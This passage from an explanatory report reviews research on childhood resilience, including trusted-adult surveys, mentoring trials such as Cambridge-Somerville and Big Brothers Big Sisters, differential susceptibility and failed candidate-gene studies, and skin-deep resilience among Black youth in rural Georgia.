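Both rows fit Werner's finding, and no child in either does well without a caring adult. But in the second row, knowing that a child has one barely helps to predict how she will turn out, and the AUC is as low as that of the ACE score in the E-Risk twins. The implications for policy also differ. Suppose the adult causes the better outcome, and a charity finds one for every child who has none. It would find adults for 54 children in the first row, about 42 of whom would become resilient, and for ten in the second, about four of whom would.

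### Adults who remember someone they could trust

Surveys of the general population include people who are doing badly, so they can supply the missing number. *Does continuous trusted adult support in childhood impart life-course resilience* (Bellis, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2017) analysed interviews with 7,047 adults in Wales and three areas of England. Interviewers asked participants whether, before age 18, they had had an adult they could trust and talk to about personal problems. About 46% said they always had.

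In this group, 9% had low mental well-being, compared with 21% of everyone else. Yet the percentages imply that 27% of the people with low well-being had always had a trusted adult, and that half of the people without low well-being had not. The survey's standard was stricter than Werner's in one way, since someone with a devoted but sometimes absent grandmother might not answer "always". Even so, the British figures are far from showing that everyone who does well had such an adult.

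The next table shows whether having a trusted adult mattered more to people who had faced more adversity. Each figure is the odds of the outcome among people who did not always have a trusted adult, divided by the odds among people who did. The figures are calculated from the odds ratios that Bellis and colleagues report, which adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, region and the poverty of the area where people now live.

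| Outcome in adulthood | No ACEs | Four or more ACEs |
|---|---|---|
| Low mental well-being | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Poor diet | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Heavy drinking every week | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Daily smoking | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Two or more of these three habits | 1.2 | 3.6 |

For diet and combinations of bad habits, a trusted adult looks protective in the strict sense, because the ratio is much larger among people with many ACEs. For mental well-being the ratio hardly changes, so a trusted adult looks promotive. The gap in percentages can still be wide. Among people with four or more ACEs in the poorest areas, Bellis and colleagues estimate that 24% of those who always had a trusted adult have low well-being, compared with 44% of the others. The gap for smoking is much smaller, at 42% and 48%. Only about 170 people with four or more ACEs always had a trusted adult, so the right-hand column is imprecise.

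The interviewers did not ask who the adult was. For many people it must have been a parent, and a parent whom a child can always confide in is less likely to beat that child. Among people with no ACEs, 51% always had a trusted adult, compared with 23% of those with four or more. Adjusting for the ACE score can't fully account for such differences in adversity, because the score doesn't measure severity. Of two people with four ACEs, the one who could confide in her mother may have had a less frightening childhood.

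As with ACEs, people's mood may distort what they remember, and contented people may recall support more readily. *Positive Childhood Experiences and Adult Mental and Relational Health* (Bethell, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a survey of one American state, adults who recalled more positive childhood experiences were less likely to have depression or poor mental health, even after adjustment for ACEs and for the support they had as adults. Adjusting for adult support partly addresses the problem of mood, since someone whose mood makes everyone seem uncaring would probably rate her present friends poorly too, but it doesn't show that her memories of childhood are accurate.

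Positive childhood experiences are common. *Prevalence of Positive Childhood Experiences Among Adults* (Sege, Swedo and colleagues, 2024) found that 53% of adults in four American states reported six or seven of them and only 12% reported two or fewer. *Positive Childhood Experiences and Adult Health and Opportunity Outcomes* (Sege, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) linked them to better education, income and health. It put the associated economic value at $215.9 billion a year, though society would gain that much only if the experiences caused the outcomes.

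Likeable and capable children may also attract caring adults, as Werner's sociable babies did. Comparing twins removes some of this problem. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes research based on Add Health, a large survey that began with American pupils in 1994–95 and asked them, when they were between 18 and 26, about mentors they had had in adolescence, including teachers and coaches. *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors* (Bell and Petkova, 2023) reports that Kraft and colleagues used twins and other comparisons in this survey and estimated that having a mentor at school raised college attendance by 9.4 percentage points. But the twin a teacher mentors may still be the keener pupil. To remove that bias, researchers have to assign mentors at random.

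### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The first large experiment of this kind began long before the Kauai study. McCord (1992), in *The Cambridge-Somerville Study*, recounts that William Healy, a doctor who advised a juvenile court, wrote in 1917 that delinquents never had anyone close to confide in. In 1935 the physician Richard Cabot set out to test whether help from counsellors could keep boys out of crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Cohort Profile*. The study covers 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13 from Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Cabot's team matched the boys in pairs, then randomly assigned one boy in each pair to the programme. Cabot added the random step because he thought matching alone was not enough.

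The programme ran from 1939 to 1944. Some boys had been considered "difficult" and others "average". The staff provided practical help as well as counselling. McCord (1978) reports that over half of the boys had tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, a quarter went to summer camp, and most came into contact with groups such as the Boy Scouts. The control boys only provided information about themselves.

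Northeastern University reports that follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in criminal behaviour between the groups. In 1975 and 1976 the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men through court, hospital and other records. She compared the 253 who had stayed in the programme after 1942 with their 253 matched controls. The men from the programme were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have become alcoholic or mentally ill, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before the age of 35. Yet McCord found that they tended to think well of the programme. Gratitude towards a helper is therefore poor evidence that the help worked, which also weakens the testimony of people who credit a mentor with saving them.

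One of several proposed explanations for the harm is that boys at summer camp learned bad habits from other troubled boys. McCord and her colleagues saw a weakness in this explanation, because the boys had chosen to go to camp and nobody knows which of the control boys would have made the same choice. The timing also fits poorly. If camp had taught the boys to break the law, the effect should probably have appeared by 1948 or 1956, when they were at the peak ages for crime.

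Other explanations concern the relationship itself. Bell and Petkova suggest that a mentor can do harm by raising unrealistic expectations, making a child more aware of his own hardship, or damaging his trust when the relationship goes wrong. Any of these could have happened in Cambridge and Somerville, but the trial compared the whole package with no programme, so its results can't identify the cause.

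The groups may also have differed from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Denise Gottfredson, who found that the control boys had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics recorded before the programme. The differences were small, and many of the characteristics must overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 19 independent differences would be. Still, a small initial disadvantage could explain part of a small later one. The finding on early death is especially fragile, because few men in any group of 253 die before 35. The evidence that the programme harmed the boys is suggestive, but there is much stronger evidence that it failed to prevent crime, since none of these three follow-ups found a benefit.

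### Two trials of Big Brothers Big Sisters

Big Brothers Big Sisters comes closer to the idea of one caring adult. A caseworker introduces a child to a screened volunteer of the same sex, and in the early 1990s most pairs spent about four hours together each week. The charity asked volunteers not to act as tutors or buy expensive gifts. Volunteers mostly took the child to restaurants, films or sports. A caseworker kept in touch with the volunteer, the child and the parent.

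In the first large trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,138 applicants aged 10 to 16 to be matched with a mentor immediately or to join an 18-month waiting list. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026) reports that 78% of the first group received a mentor. After 18 months, 6% of the group offered mentoring had started using illegal drugs, compared with 12% of the control group. The group offered mentoring also reported hitting someone an average of 1.8 times in the past year, compared with 2.7 times in the control group. Their average school grade was 2.71, compared with 2.63, a difference that could be due to chance.

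These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers tested 48 outcomes and only eight showed a statistically significant benefit. The children also reported on themselves to interviewers who knew each child's group. Bell and Petkova re-examined 21 kinds of behaviour, such as skipping school, stealing and visiting a museum. Only three differences were significant on their own, but nearly all 21 favoured the children offered a mentor. A pattern this consistent hardly ever appeared when Bell and Petkova shuffled the group labels at random. Mentoring probably improved what children reported about their behaviour, though the trial is too small to show which behaviours changed.

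They then linked 883 of the participants to American tax records, which do not depend on participants' memory or gratitude. By their early thirties, 61% of the mentoring group had enrolled in college, compared with 51% of the control group. The mentoring group was also somewhat more likely to have married and less likely to have had a child as a teenager, but either difference could be due to chance. The two groups were equally likely to have been in prison between 2011 and 2014.

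A second trial, which enrolled 1,358 young people between 2018 and 2020, avoided some of these weaknesses. The researchers named four main outcomes in advance and collected answers through an online survey. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, reports the four-year results.

| Outcome | Control group | Offered a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Violent delinquency, past 2.5 years | 43% | 30% |
| Repeated substance use, past 6 months | 31% | 18% |
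| Property-related delinquency, past 2.5 years | 34% | 26% |
| Arrested, past 4 years | 13% | 9% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The difference in property offences was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, and the difference in arrests was never significant. Only the arrest data come from official records, so the best evidence on behaviour still depends on what families chose to report.

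More families also dropped out of the mentoring group. Researchers obtained data on violence for 84% of the control group but only 75% of those offered a mentor. If the nine extra missing children in every hundred had all been violent, and the rest of the missing resembled those who answered, the rate in the mentoring group would be about 36%, still below the control group's 43%. The same calculation gives 25% instead of 18% for substance use, and 33% instead of 26% for property offences, almost as high as the control group's 34%. Dropouts could therefore account for much of the apparent benefit, but only an extreme pattern could account for all of it.

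Both trials compare everyone offered a mentor, including the children for whom the charity never found a volunteer, with everyone not offered one. In the second trial, only 68% of the mentoring group had a mentor at any point in the four years. If the offer had no effect on the others, the average effect on children who had a mentor was larger than the effect reported in the tables.

### The claim about earnings

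In January 2025 the charity's president told Marketplace (2025) that participants had 15% higher lifetime earnings than a control group. Big Brothers Big Sisters of America's *First-of-its-kind study reveals mentorship as a cost-effective solution to drive socioeconomic mobility* (2025) adds that the government would recover the cost within seven years through higher tax revenue. The randomized trial had not found this gain in earnings, though listeners could easily conclude that it had.

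In the trial, people offered a mentor earned about $1,600 less a year than the control group between the ages of 25 and 30. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 28% loss to a 17% gain. Bell and Petkova therefore turned to records from the charity's Boston branch, which covered 4,067 applicants, and compared those who received a mentor with those who did not. Those with a mentor earned about 20% more in their early twenties. The figure of 15% is a weighted average of the two estimates, with the Boston estimate given 79% of the weight.

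Nobody assigned the Boston applicants at random. Some parents may have pushed harder for a mentor, while caseworkers may have given priority to children in worse trouble. Bell and Petkova adjusted for family income and neighbourhood, but they could not use the caseworkers' notes on each child, which the branch had destroyed. They defend their method by pointing out that it gives a gain in college attendance of about 7 percentage points, close to the 10 points in the trial. This supports the college result more than the result on earnings, where the trial pointed the other way and even the Boston data cover only a few years of people's working lives.

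### When matches end early

A child who has already lost a parent may take it badly when a volunteer stops coming. The charity asks volunteers to commit to at least a year, but in the first trial the average match had lasted just under a year when researchers measured the results. Matches in Boston lasted 2.4 years on average, and about one in ten lasted six years or more.

Among the matched children in Boston, each additional year with a mentor was associated with a rise of 0.9 percentage points in college attendance and about $240 more in annual income. But a match is likely to end early if the child's family keeps moving or his behaviour drives the volunteer away, and either problem could also keep him out of college. Bell and Petkova tried to account for this by comparing siblings whose matches differed in length, and by using cases where the volunteer moved away. The estimates were still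 positive but no longer statistically significant.

There is no sign in the Boston figures that short matches were worse than none, at least for college. If each year adds 0.9 points, a match of average length would add about 2 points, so about 5 points of the 7-point advantage would remain even for the shortest matches. This estimate assumes that the benefit rises steadily with time, so it could miss harm from matches that collapse within weeks. It also doesn't measure whether a child was hurt or became less trusting. No trial has randomly assigned how long a mentor stays, and making volunteers leave in order to do so would be unethical.

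A short relationship can have lasting effects if it comes at the right moment. In a German experiment by Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2025), researchers randomly assigned some children from poorer families a mentor for one year. Those children were 20% more likely to enter an academic secondary school. German schools sort pupils early, so a year of encouragement beforehand may change the rest of a child's education.

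### An additional adult

The mentoring trials mostly tested whether an additional caring adult helped children who already had one. A parent or guardian had to apply to Big Brothers Big Sisters, attend an interview and approve the volunteer, so the children had someone at home who cared enough to ask for help. Many still came from troubled homes, with a family history of substance abuse in 39% of cases and domestic violence in 29%. The agencies also preferred children whose emotional problems were not too severe for a mentor to handle.

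Bell and Petkova estimate that a typical mentor spent 220 hours with a child in all, about 3% of the time an average parent would spend. It is encouraging that so little contact could raise college attendance by 10 points, and this is good evidence that an assigned adult can be useful. But we can't infer from it what would happen to a child who had only the volunteer. The grandmothers of Kauai often did much of the daily work of raising a child for years, and their involvement didn't depend on a programme. Among randomized trials, the closest test of such a relationship is the foster care trial in Bucharest, where the new adult became the child's parent in practice.

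Observational studies link a lasting bond to better lives, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the bond and how much from the kind of child or family that has one. The trials give firmer evidence, but only that a well-supported volunteer can do some good. The Massachusetts boys gained nothing measurable from years of professional attention, which is a reason not to assume that every adult a programme might assign will help. The Big Brothers Big Sisters trials probably also missed children with no relative willing to fill in an application form, who may need a caring adult most.

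## Why children differ in sensitivity to their upbringing

Two children can have the same ACE score, or join the same mentoring programme, and turn out very differently. This may be because some children react more strongly than others to whatever happens to them. The American paediatrician Thomas Boyce and his colleagues found evidence for this in two studies of childhood illness published in 1995.

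In one study, 137 children aged three to five did mildly demanding tasks while the team measured changes in their heart rate and blood pressure. A nurse then examined them every week for six months for respiratory infections. In the other study, the team took blood from 99 five-year-olds just before and after they started school, to see how their immune systems reacted, and asked parents about illness over 12 weeks. Reactivity alone did not predict illness in either study. Children who reacted little were ill about equally often whether or not their childcare centre or family was stressful. Highly reactive children were ill most often in stressful settings and least often in calm ones.

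According to the older diathesis-stress model, some people have a predisposition, or diathesis, that makes adversity more harmful to them. This would explain the extra illness under stress, but not why the same children should be healthier than others when life is calm. Differential susceptibility is the hypothesis that the children most harmed by bad conditions also gain most from good ones.

Boyce and the psychologist Bruce Ellis developed the idea in *Biological sensitivity to context* (2005). They borrowed the Swedish expression "dandelion child" for a child who does well almost anywhere, and added "orchid child" for one who does poorly if neglected but flourishes with good care.

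### Why evolution might favour a mixture

The developmental psychologist Jay Belsky had argued since the 1990s that children should have evolved to differ in this way, because parents raise them for a future that nobody can foresee. For example, a father might teach his children to distrust strangers. The children who learn this best will be safest if the world they grow up into is dangerous, but if it is peaceful, they will miss opportunities that a less impressionable brother takes. A family with both kinds of children is therefore more likely to have some who do well in either world. Their success also helps to pass on some of their siblings' genes, because full siblings share on average half of their genetic variation.

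*Dandelions, tulips and orchids* (Lionetti, Aron and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer simulation that suggests why sensitive individuals might be a minority. In the simulation, sensitivity was an advantage only while most others lacked it. For example, an animal that notices the best feeding ground gains little if all the others notice it too.

Boyce and Ellis gave early experience a larger role. They proposed that high reactivity develops both in very harsh homes, where a child needs to detect threats, and in very supportive ones, where she can benefit from the support. *Association of Childhood Adversity With Differential Susceptibility of Transdiagnostic Psychopathology* fits the first half of this proposal. Adults who had faced a lot of childhood adversity reacted more strongly to rising stress, and their symptoms also fell further when their lives improved. But people with many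 symptoms have more room for improvement, which may explain part of the result.

These arguments show how differences in sensitivity could have evolved, but not that they did. They also don't imply that sensitive children gain as much in good conditions as they lose in bad ones. Del Giudice (2017) argues that evolved interactions between people and their environments probably tend towards the diathesis-stress pattern, in which the losses in bad conditions are larger than the gains in good ones.

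### Telling the two models apart

An example with invented numbers shows how the models differ. Suppose E is the quality of a child's conditions, from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good), and a score measures how well the child is doing. A less sensitive child scores 50 + 2E and a sensitive child scores 50 + 10E. In the diathesis-stress model, a vulnerable child does as badly as the sensitive child in bad conditions but no better than the less sensitive child in good conditions.

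| Conditions (E) | Less sensitive child | Sensitive child (differential susceptibility) | Vulnerable child (diathesis-stress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 46 | 30 | 30 |
| −1 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| +1 | 52 | 60 | 52 |
| +2 | 54 | 70 | 54 |

The sensitive and vulnerable children have identical scores from −2 to 0, so a researcher who recruited only from bad and average homes could not tell the models apart, however many families took part. Much of the early research had this limitation. *ORCHIDS*, the protocol for a trial of parenting support, notes that studies of children's vulnerability typically measured only adversity and bad outcomes. A checklist of symptoms causes a similar problem even in a sample with excellent homes, because a flourishing child cannot have fewer than zero symptoms.

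If the sample includes good conditions, researchers usually fit a straight line to each group and estimate where the lines cross. Differential susceptibility requires the lines to cross within the range of conditions that the children experienced, whereas under diathesis-stress they meet only at the good end of that range or beyond it. The estimate also has to be precise enough to rule out a crossing there. In *Interaction between Risk Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms of Developmental Dyslexia and Parental Education*, the lines for children's reading crossed at 3.21 on the scale of parents' education, and the whole 95% confidence interval, from 2.50 to 3.91, fell within the range of the families studied.

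Another method finds the range of conditions in which the groups' scores reliably differ. *Three-way interaction effects of early life stress, positive parenting and FKBP5* explains that one such range supports diathesis-stress, while two support differential susceptibility, with the sensitive group doing worse in one and better in the other. Researchers look only within two standard deviations of average conditions, because the lines plotting each group's scores against conditions will always cross somewhere unless they are parallel.

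Researchers also use two summary numbers. The proportion of interaction is the share of the area between the lines that lies on the good side of the crossing. It is 0.5 for the sensitive child in the table. The proportion affected is the share of children whose conditions are better than the crossing point. By a published rule, a proportion of interaction between 0.40 and 0.60, or a proportion affected of at least 0.16, supports differential susceptibility. In *Maternal Personality and Child Temperamental Reactivity*, a study of infants in China, the proportion of interaction was 0.37 and the proportion affected was 0.40. Only the second met the standard, and the researchers counted the result as support.

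The second standard can be too easy to meet. Suppose a researcher has one vulnerable child at each of the five levels in the table and fits a straight line to their scores. The best fit is 45.2 + 6E, which crosses the less sensitive child's line at E = 1.2. In the best conditions, the fitted line puts the vulnerable child ahead by 57.2 to 54, although the true scores are equal. One child in five is beyond the crossing, so the proportion affected is 0.20 and the result is wrongly classed as differential susceptibility. The proportion of interaction is about 0.06, which correctly indicates that it is not. Researchers can avoid this error by testing whether a curve fits better than a line, as the Chinese study did.

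### Difficult babies and sensitivity questionnaires

Some of the best evidence for differential susceptibility comes from babies who cry easily and are hard to soothe. Wikipedia (2011) summarizes Michael Pluess and Belsky's analysis of 761 children in a large American child care study. At four and a half, those who had been difficult infants had the most behaviour problems if their child care had been poor and the fewest if it had been good. Teachers rated the behaviour, so the result does not simply reflect parents' views of their own children.

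Assary, Krebs and Eley (2023), in *Practitioner Review*, cite a broader review that found the same pattern for parenting. Children with a difficult temperament suffered more from negative parenting and benefited more from positive parenting. Such studies can still be confounded, because they don't randomly assign children to parents. For example, a mother may stay patient with a fussy baby because he is already settling down, which could also partly explain his later good behaviour.

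Other researchers measure sensitivity with a questionnaire, the Highly Sensitive Person scale, which the psychologists Elaine and Arthur Aron developed. People report, for example, whether they are easily overwhelmed by strong sensory input or deeply moved by music. There are also versions for children. In one study in the *Practitioner Review*, researchers followed 264 children with an average age of nearly five. Over two years, the behaviour of highly sensitive children worsened more than other children's when parenting was negative and improved more when it was positive.

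Lionetti and colleagues used the adult scale to test whether people divide into orchids and dandelions. They analysed the answers of 901 American psychology students with a statistical method for finding hidden groups, and concluded that there were three: roughly 30% with low sensitivity, 40% with medium and 30% with high. They named the middle group tulips.

The evidence for three separate types is weak. Lionetti and colleagues found that total scores were roughly normally distributed and that the groups differed in degree, since the average on every part of the scale rose from dandelions to tulips to orchids. One standard measure of fit kept improving as they added groups, up to six, the most they tried. They stopped at three because another test showed no significant gain from a fourth. But that test did not clearly favour three groups over two in half of the sample, or in another sample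 of 503 people. A method for finding groups can divide up a trait that is actually continuous, just as it could sort people into short, medium and tall.

The sizes of the sensitivity groups also vary between studies. *Environmental sensitivity in young adolescents*, a Polish study, cites earlier research in which the low-sensitivity group made up 14% to 35% of young people. It found a larger low group and a smaller medium group than some of those studies. *Alexithymia and Sensory Processing Sensitivity* illustrates a common method that fixes the group sizes in advance, classifying the lowest 30% of scorers as low-sensitivity "dandelions" and the highest 30% as high-sensitivity "orchids". People just below and just above the upper cutoff may hardly differ.

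It is also unclear how well the questionnaire measures sensitivity. Lionetti and colleagues showed happy and sad film clips to 230 students in London. The sensitivity score's correlation with the change in mood was only 0.14 for the happy clip and 0.11 for the sad one, so the score accounted for about 2% and 1% of the differences in mood change between students. Its correlation with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, was 0.56. High scorers may therefore mainly be anxious people, which fits the diathesis-stress model at least as well. However, watching a short film is very different from growing up in a family, and sensitivity to parenting could be stronger.

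### Trials with a test of sensitivity

Randomized trials can show whether sensitive children gain more from help. Lionetti and colleagues describe two school programmes. In one, which aimed to build resilience, pupils in the top quarter for sensitivity became less depressed, while those in the bottom quarter did not benefit. The other was an anti-bullying programme, tested in a trial with 2,042 children. As a result of the programme, boys in the top quarter were bullied less and had fewer emotional problems, while boys in the bottom quarter did not improve.

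These findings are promising, but an effect that is significant in one quarter and not in another doesn't prove that the two quarters differ. The effect may be just large enough to detect in one and just too small in the other. Comparing the effects directly is a better test. The anti-bullying result for boys also needs to be repeated, because dividing a sample by both sex and sensitivity gives more opportunities to find a difference by chance.

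Even a clear difference would not show which model is right, because both predict that a programme for badly treated children will help some of them much more than others. In the table, moving from −2 to 0 adds 20 points for both the sensitive child and the vulnerable one, but only 4 for the less sensitive child. To support differential susceptibility, a trial has to show that, among the children who received help, the sensitive ones ended up doing better than the less sensitive ones.

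### The rise and fall of the candidate genes

If sensitivity is partly inherited, researchers might hope to find the genes responsible. They began with candidate genes, which they chose in advance for their known roles in the brain. One was MAOA, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and other chemical messengers.

In 2002 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues reported that, among men in New Zealand's Dunedin study, childhood maltreatment was more strongly associated with antisocial behaviour in those with a variant of the MAOA gene that produces less of the enzyme. Men with both the variant and a history of maltreatment made up 12% of the group but accounted for 44% of its violent convictions, nearly six times as many per man as the rest.

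A year later the team reported a similar result for depression, involving the serotonin transporter gene. A stretch of DNA that controls this gene comes in a short and a long form. Among 847 members of the same cohort, stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who had at least one short copy. The two papers prompted many similar studies, partly because they seemed to show exactly how genes and environment interact.

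In *Vulnerability genes or plasticity genes?*, Belsky, Jonassaint and colleagues (2009) reinterpreted such findings, arguing that people with the supposed risk variants were also the most likely to benefit from support, or simply from the absence of adversity. *Beyond diathesis stress*, published the same year, made this case for temperament and genes together. The variants became known as plasticity genes.

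By then other researchers were failing to repeat the result for depression. Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 people in 2009. Stressful events predicted depression, but the serotonin transporter variant made no difference, alone or in combination with stress. In 2011 Katja Karg and colleagues pooled 54 studies by a different method and found an interaction between the variant and stress, which seemed strongest for childhood maltreatment. But they relied on published results, and journals are more likely to publish a positive finding than a negative one.

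Two larger analyses reduced that problem. Robert Culverhouse and colleagues (2018) agreed on a protocol in advance and had teams around the world apply it to their own data, which covered 38,802 people. They found no strong interaction that held generally. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, the candidates were no more closely related to depression than other genes, and taking childhood trauma or other adversity into account did not change this.

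Defenders of the early work reply that very large studies measure adversity crudely, often with a few questions that people answer decades later. Crude measurement could hide a modest interaction, but it does not explain why the candidate genes also failed when researchers tested them without taking adversity into account, or why small studies so often found large effects.

The MAOA result has held up better but is also still doubtful. A 2014 meta-analysis by Amy Byrd and Stephen Manuck supported it in men, but that same year Brett Haberstick and colleagues did not find it in more than 4,000 American men.

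Most reported interactions between genes and environments could be false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 combinations of a gene, an environment and an outcome, and only ten of the interactions are real. Small samples might detect two of the ten. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the 990 false combinations would also look significant. Only one in 26 significant results would then be real, and journals might publish mostly the significant ones. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller found signs of this problem in 2011, when they reviewed the first decade of this research. Of the studies that reported a new interaction, 96% had a significant result, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat one.

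Some papers continued to rely on candidate genes after these failures. *Two Different Mismatches*, published in 2022, still lists the short form of the serotonin transporter gene and a variant of the dopamine gene DRD2 as established "plasticity alleles". The studies of reading and parenting mentioned above for their crossing points and regions of significance also used candidate genes. Their methods are sound for describing an interaction, but testing the shape of an interaction cannot show that it is real.

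### Genes and foster care in Bucharest

In 2012 Stacy Drury and colleagues studied candidate genes in the Bucharest foster care trial, looking at how indiscriminately friendly the children were with strangers. Children with two short copies of the serotonin transporter gene were the most indiscriminate group under usual care and the least indiscriminate in foster care. Children with a long copy differed little between the two forms of care. The researchers reported a similar pattern for a variant of BDNF, a gene involved in nerve cell growth.

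Differential susceptibility predicts this pattern, in which children with two short copies did worst without a family and best with one. Random assignment strengthens the result but doesn't rule out chance, because the groups were small. Only about a fifth of people of European descent have two short copies, so of the 136 children, about a dozen in each half of the trial would have had them.

In 2015 Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and Marinus van IJzendoorn pooled 22 randomized experiments of this kind. The correlation between the programme and the outcome was 0.33 among children with the supposed plasticity variants and 0.08 among the others. This difference is the best argument for keeping the question open, but most of the experiments were small and tested the same few genes, so they are vulnerable to the errors that misled earlier researchers. There is strong evidence that foster care in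 Bucharest helped children on average, but not that the benefit depended on these variants.

### From single genes to whole genomes

Twin studies support the idea that sensitivity is partly inherited, although they do not identify specific genes. Assary, Zavos and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic architecture of Environmental Sensitivity reflects multiple heritable components*, gave a sensitivity questionnaire to adolescent twins. *Individual Differences and Susceptibility to Burnout Syndrome* reports that the study found a heritability of 0.47, which means that genetic differences accounted for about 47% of the variation in scores. The same paper reports that different genetic influences underlay sensitivity to positive and to negative experiences. If so, being easily hurt and being easily helped may be partly separate traits, which does not fit the orchid image well.

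Researchers now look for genes that affect sensitivity by scanning the whole genome instead of choosing candidate genes. Robert Keers devised a way to do this with identical twins, who differ mostly because of separate experiences, chance or measurement error. Pairs with genes for high sensitivity should differ more than other pairs. Researchers can therefore look for variants that are more common in pairs that differ more, and use them to give any child a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants.

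Keers and colleagues tested such a score in other children. According to the *Practitioner Review*, those with high scores had more emotional problems than others if the parenting they received was negative and fewer if it was positive. Parenting made little difference to children with low scores.

In *Genetics of monozygotic twins reveals the impact of environmental sensitivity* (2025), Assary, Coleman and colleagues applied the method to about ten times as many people. They combined 11 studies, which included up to 21,792 identical twins, and looked at seven traits, including depression, anxiety and wellbeing. They found 13 statistically significant associations: two with single variants, two with genes and nine with sets of genes. The significance threshold for single variants allowed for the number of variants in the genome but not for the number of traits. Dividing it by seven would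 leave only one of the two single-variant associations.

The study also estimated how much of the variation in twin differences the measured variants together explain. The estimates ranged from 0 to 18%, and none was distinguishable from zero. The highest, for symptoms of ADHD in adolescents, had a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A score based on a tenth of the data needs further testing before anyone relies on it, because even a sample this large could not measure the genetic contribution.

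In adults, the genetic variants that raise the risk of depression were also associated with larger differences in depression between twins, but this was not clear in children. The method measures how much twins differ, not whether good or bad experiences caused the difference, so the finding is not clear evidence for orchids. The diathesis-stress model would predict that the same variants raise both the average level of depression and its spread, because in that model vulnerable people do worse in bad conditions and gain no extra benefit from good ones.

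### What an average can conceal

Although the candidate genes failed, children may still differ in sensitivity, and even modest differences would affect how to interpret the averages in resilience research. Suppose three children in ten follow the sensitive line in the table and seven follow the less sensitive one. Improving conditions by one step raises the average by 4.4 points, but the sensitive children gain 10 and the others 2. *Infant Mental Health Research in Africa* notes that the average results of early programmes may likewise combine large effects on some children with small effects on others. Similarly, a small average harm from poor rearing could conceal serious harm to a minority.

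Many of the children who do well in a high-risk group may have been less sensitive to begin with. If so, their success is a poor guide to how a sensitive child would fare in the same home. Differences in sensitivity are also one possible reason why ACE scores predict outcomes only weakly.

Evidence suggests that sensitivity varies by degrees. If so, dandelions are not a separate group of children unaffected by their upbringing. Even the less sensitive child in the table scores 8 points lower in the worst conditions than in the best. Extreme deprivation may also have larger effects than extrapolating from ordinary homes would suggest. Only about a fifth of the long-deprived Romanian adoptees were free of problems throughout. Some of the others would have had problems anyway, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that severe neglect harms only a sensitive minority.

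Nobody can yet reliably tell which children are sensitive. Assary, Krebs and Eley knew of no study that had tested whether the questionnaires, physical reactions and genetic scores measure the same thing, or that had followed people's sensitivity across their lives. They worry about websites that already offer to assess children's sensitivity by questionnaire or DNA test. A low score would be a poor reason to give a child less help. In the school programmes, the least sensitive pupils showed no benefit, so those who were struggling may have needed a different kind of help.

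## Outward success with hidden costs to health

A child can be resilient in one respect and not in another. Many of the adults who did well on Kauai had headaches or backaches, but these are a poor measure of strain on the body. Gene Brody of the University of Georgia and Gregory Miller and Edith Chen of Northwestern University have measured that strain more directly, starting with Black teenagers in rural Georgia. They found that the disadvantaged teenagers who seemed to be coping best often had the most strain. They call this pattern skin-deep resilience, meaning outward success after adversity combined with worse physical health.

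### Self-control and allostatic load in rural Georgia

Brody, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Resilience Only Skin Deep?*, studied 489 Black young people from nine poor counties. Almost half of the families lived below the poverty line, although the main caregiver worked 39 hours a week on average. Each year from age 11 to 13, the team counted six risk factors in the family:

- poverty
- a caregiver who had not finished high school
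- a caregiver without a job
- a single parent
- welfare payments
- an income that the caregiver considered too low for the family's needs

Teachers rated each child on self-control (for example, sticking with a long and unpleasant task) and on competence at schoolwork and with friends. The researchers added the two ratings and treated a high total as a sign of striving. But some children get good grades without much effort, so the total also measures ability.

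At 19, the participants reported their depressive symptoms, behaviour problems and substance use. The team also measured their allostatic load, the wear and tear that repeated stress causes in the body, using systolic and diastolic blood pressure, body mass index, and the amounts of three stress hormones in urine collected overnight. The score is the number of these six measurements on which a person fell in the riskiest quarter of the sample. The average is therefore about 1.5 however healthy the group is, and someone with a high score is worse off than her peers but isn't necessarily ill.

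The table, calculated from the published results, compares children their teachers rated highly (one standard deviation above average) with children rated poorly (one below). Each figure is the difference between them at age 19, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the highly rated children did better.

| Outcome at 19 | Low-risk families | High-risk families |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | −0.18 | −0.53 |
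| Behaviour problems and substance use | −0.17 | −0.56 |
| Allostatic load | −0.21 | +0.30 |

Children whom teachers rated highly had better mental health on average, but the differences were statistically significant only in high-risk families, where highly rated children also had a higher allostatic load. The difference in allostatic load was modest, at 0.30 standard deviations, or less than half a point on the six-point scale. The interaction between risk and teachers' ratings explained only 1.5% of the variation in allostatic load.

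The same team later analysed 452 young people from this cohort in *Neighborhood Poverty, College Attendance, and Diverging Profiles of Substance Use*. Those from poor neighbourhoods who went to college used less tobacco, alcohol and marijuana, but had a higher allostatic load. The result is not an independent replication, because these are largely the same people as in the earlier study.

### Epigenetic age

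Miller, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Self-control forecasts better psychosocial outcomes but faster epigenetic aging in low-SES youth*, tested the idea in a new group of 292 Black teenagers from rural Georgia. They used epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from methyl groups, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. If the estimate is higher than the person's real age, researchers say the person is ageing faster. In adults, faster epigenetic ageing predicts earlier death.

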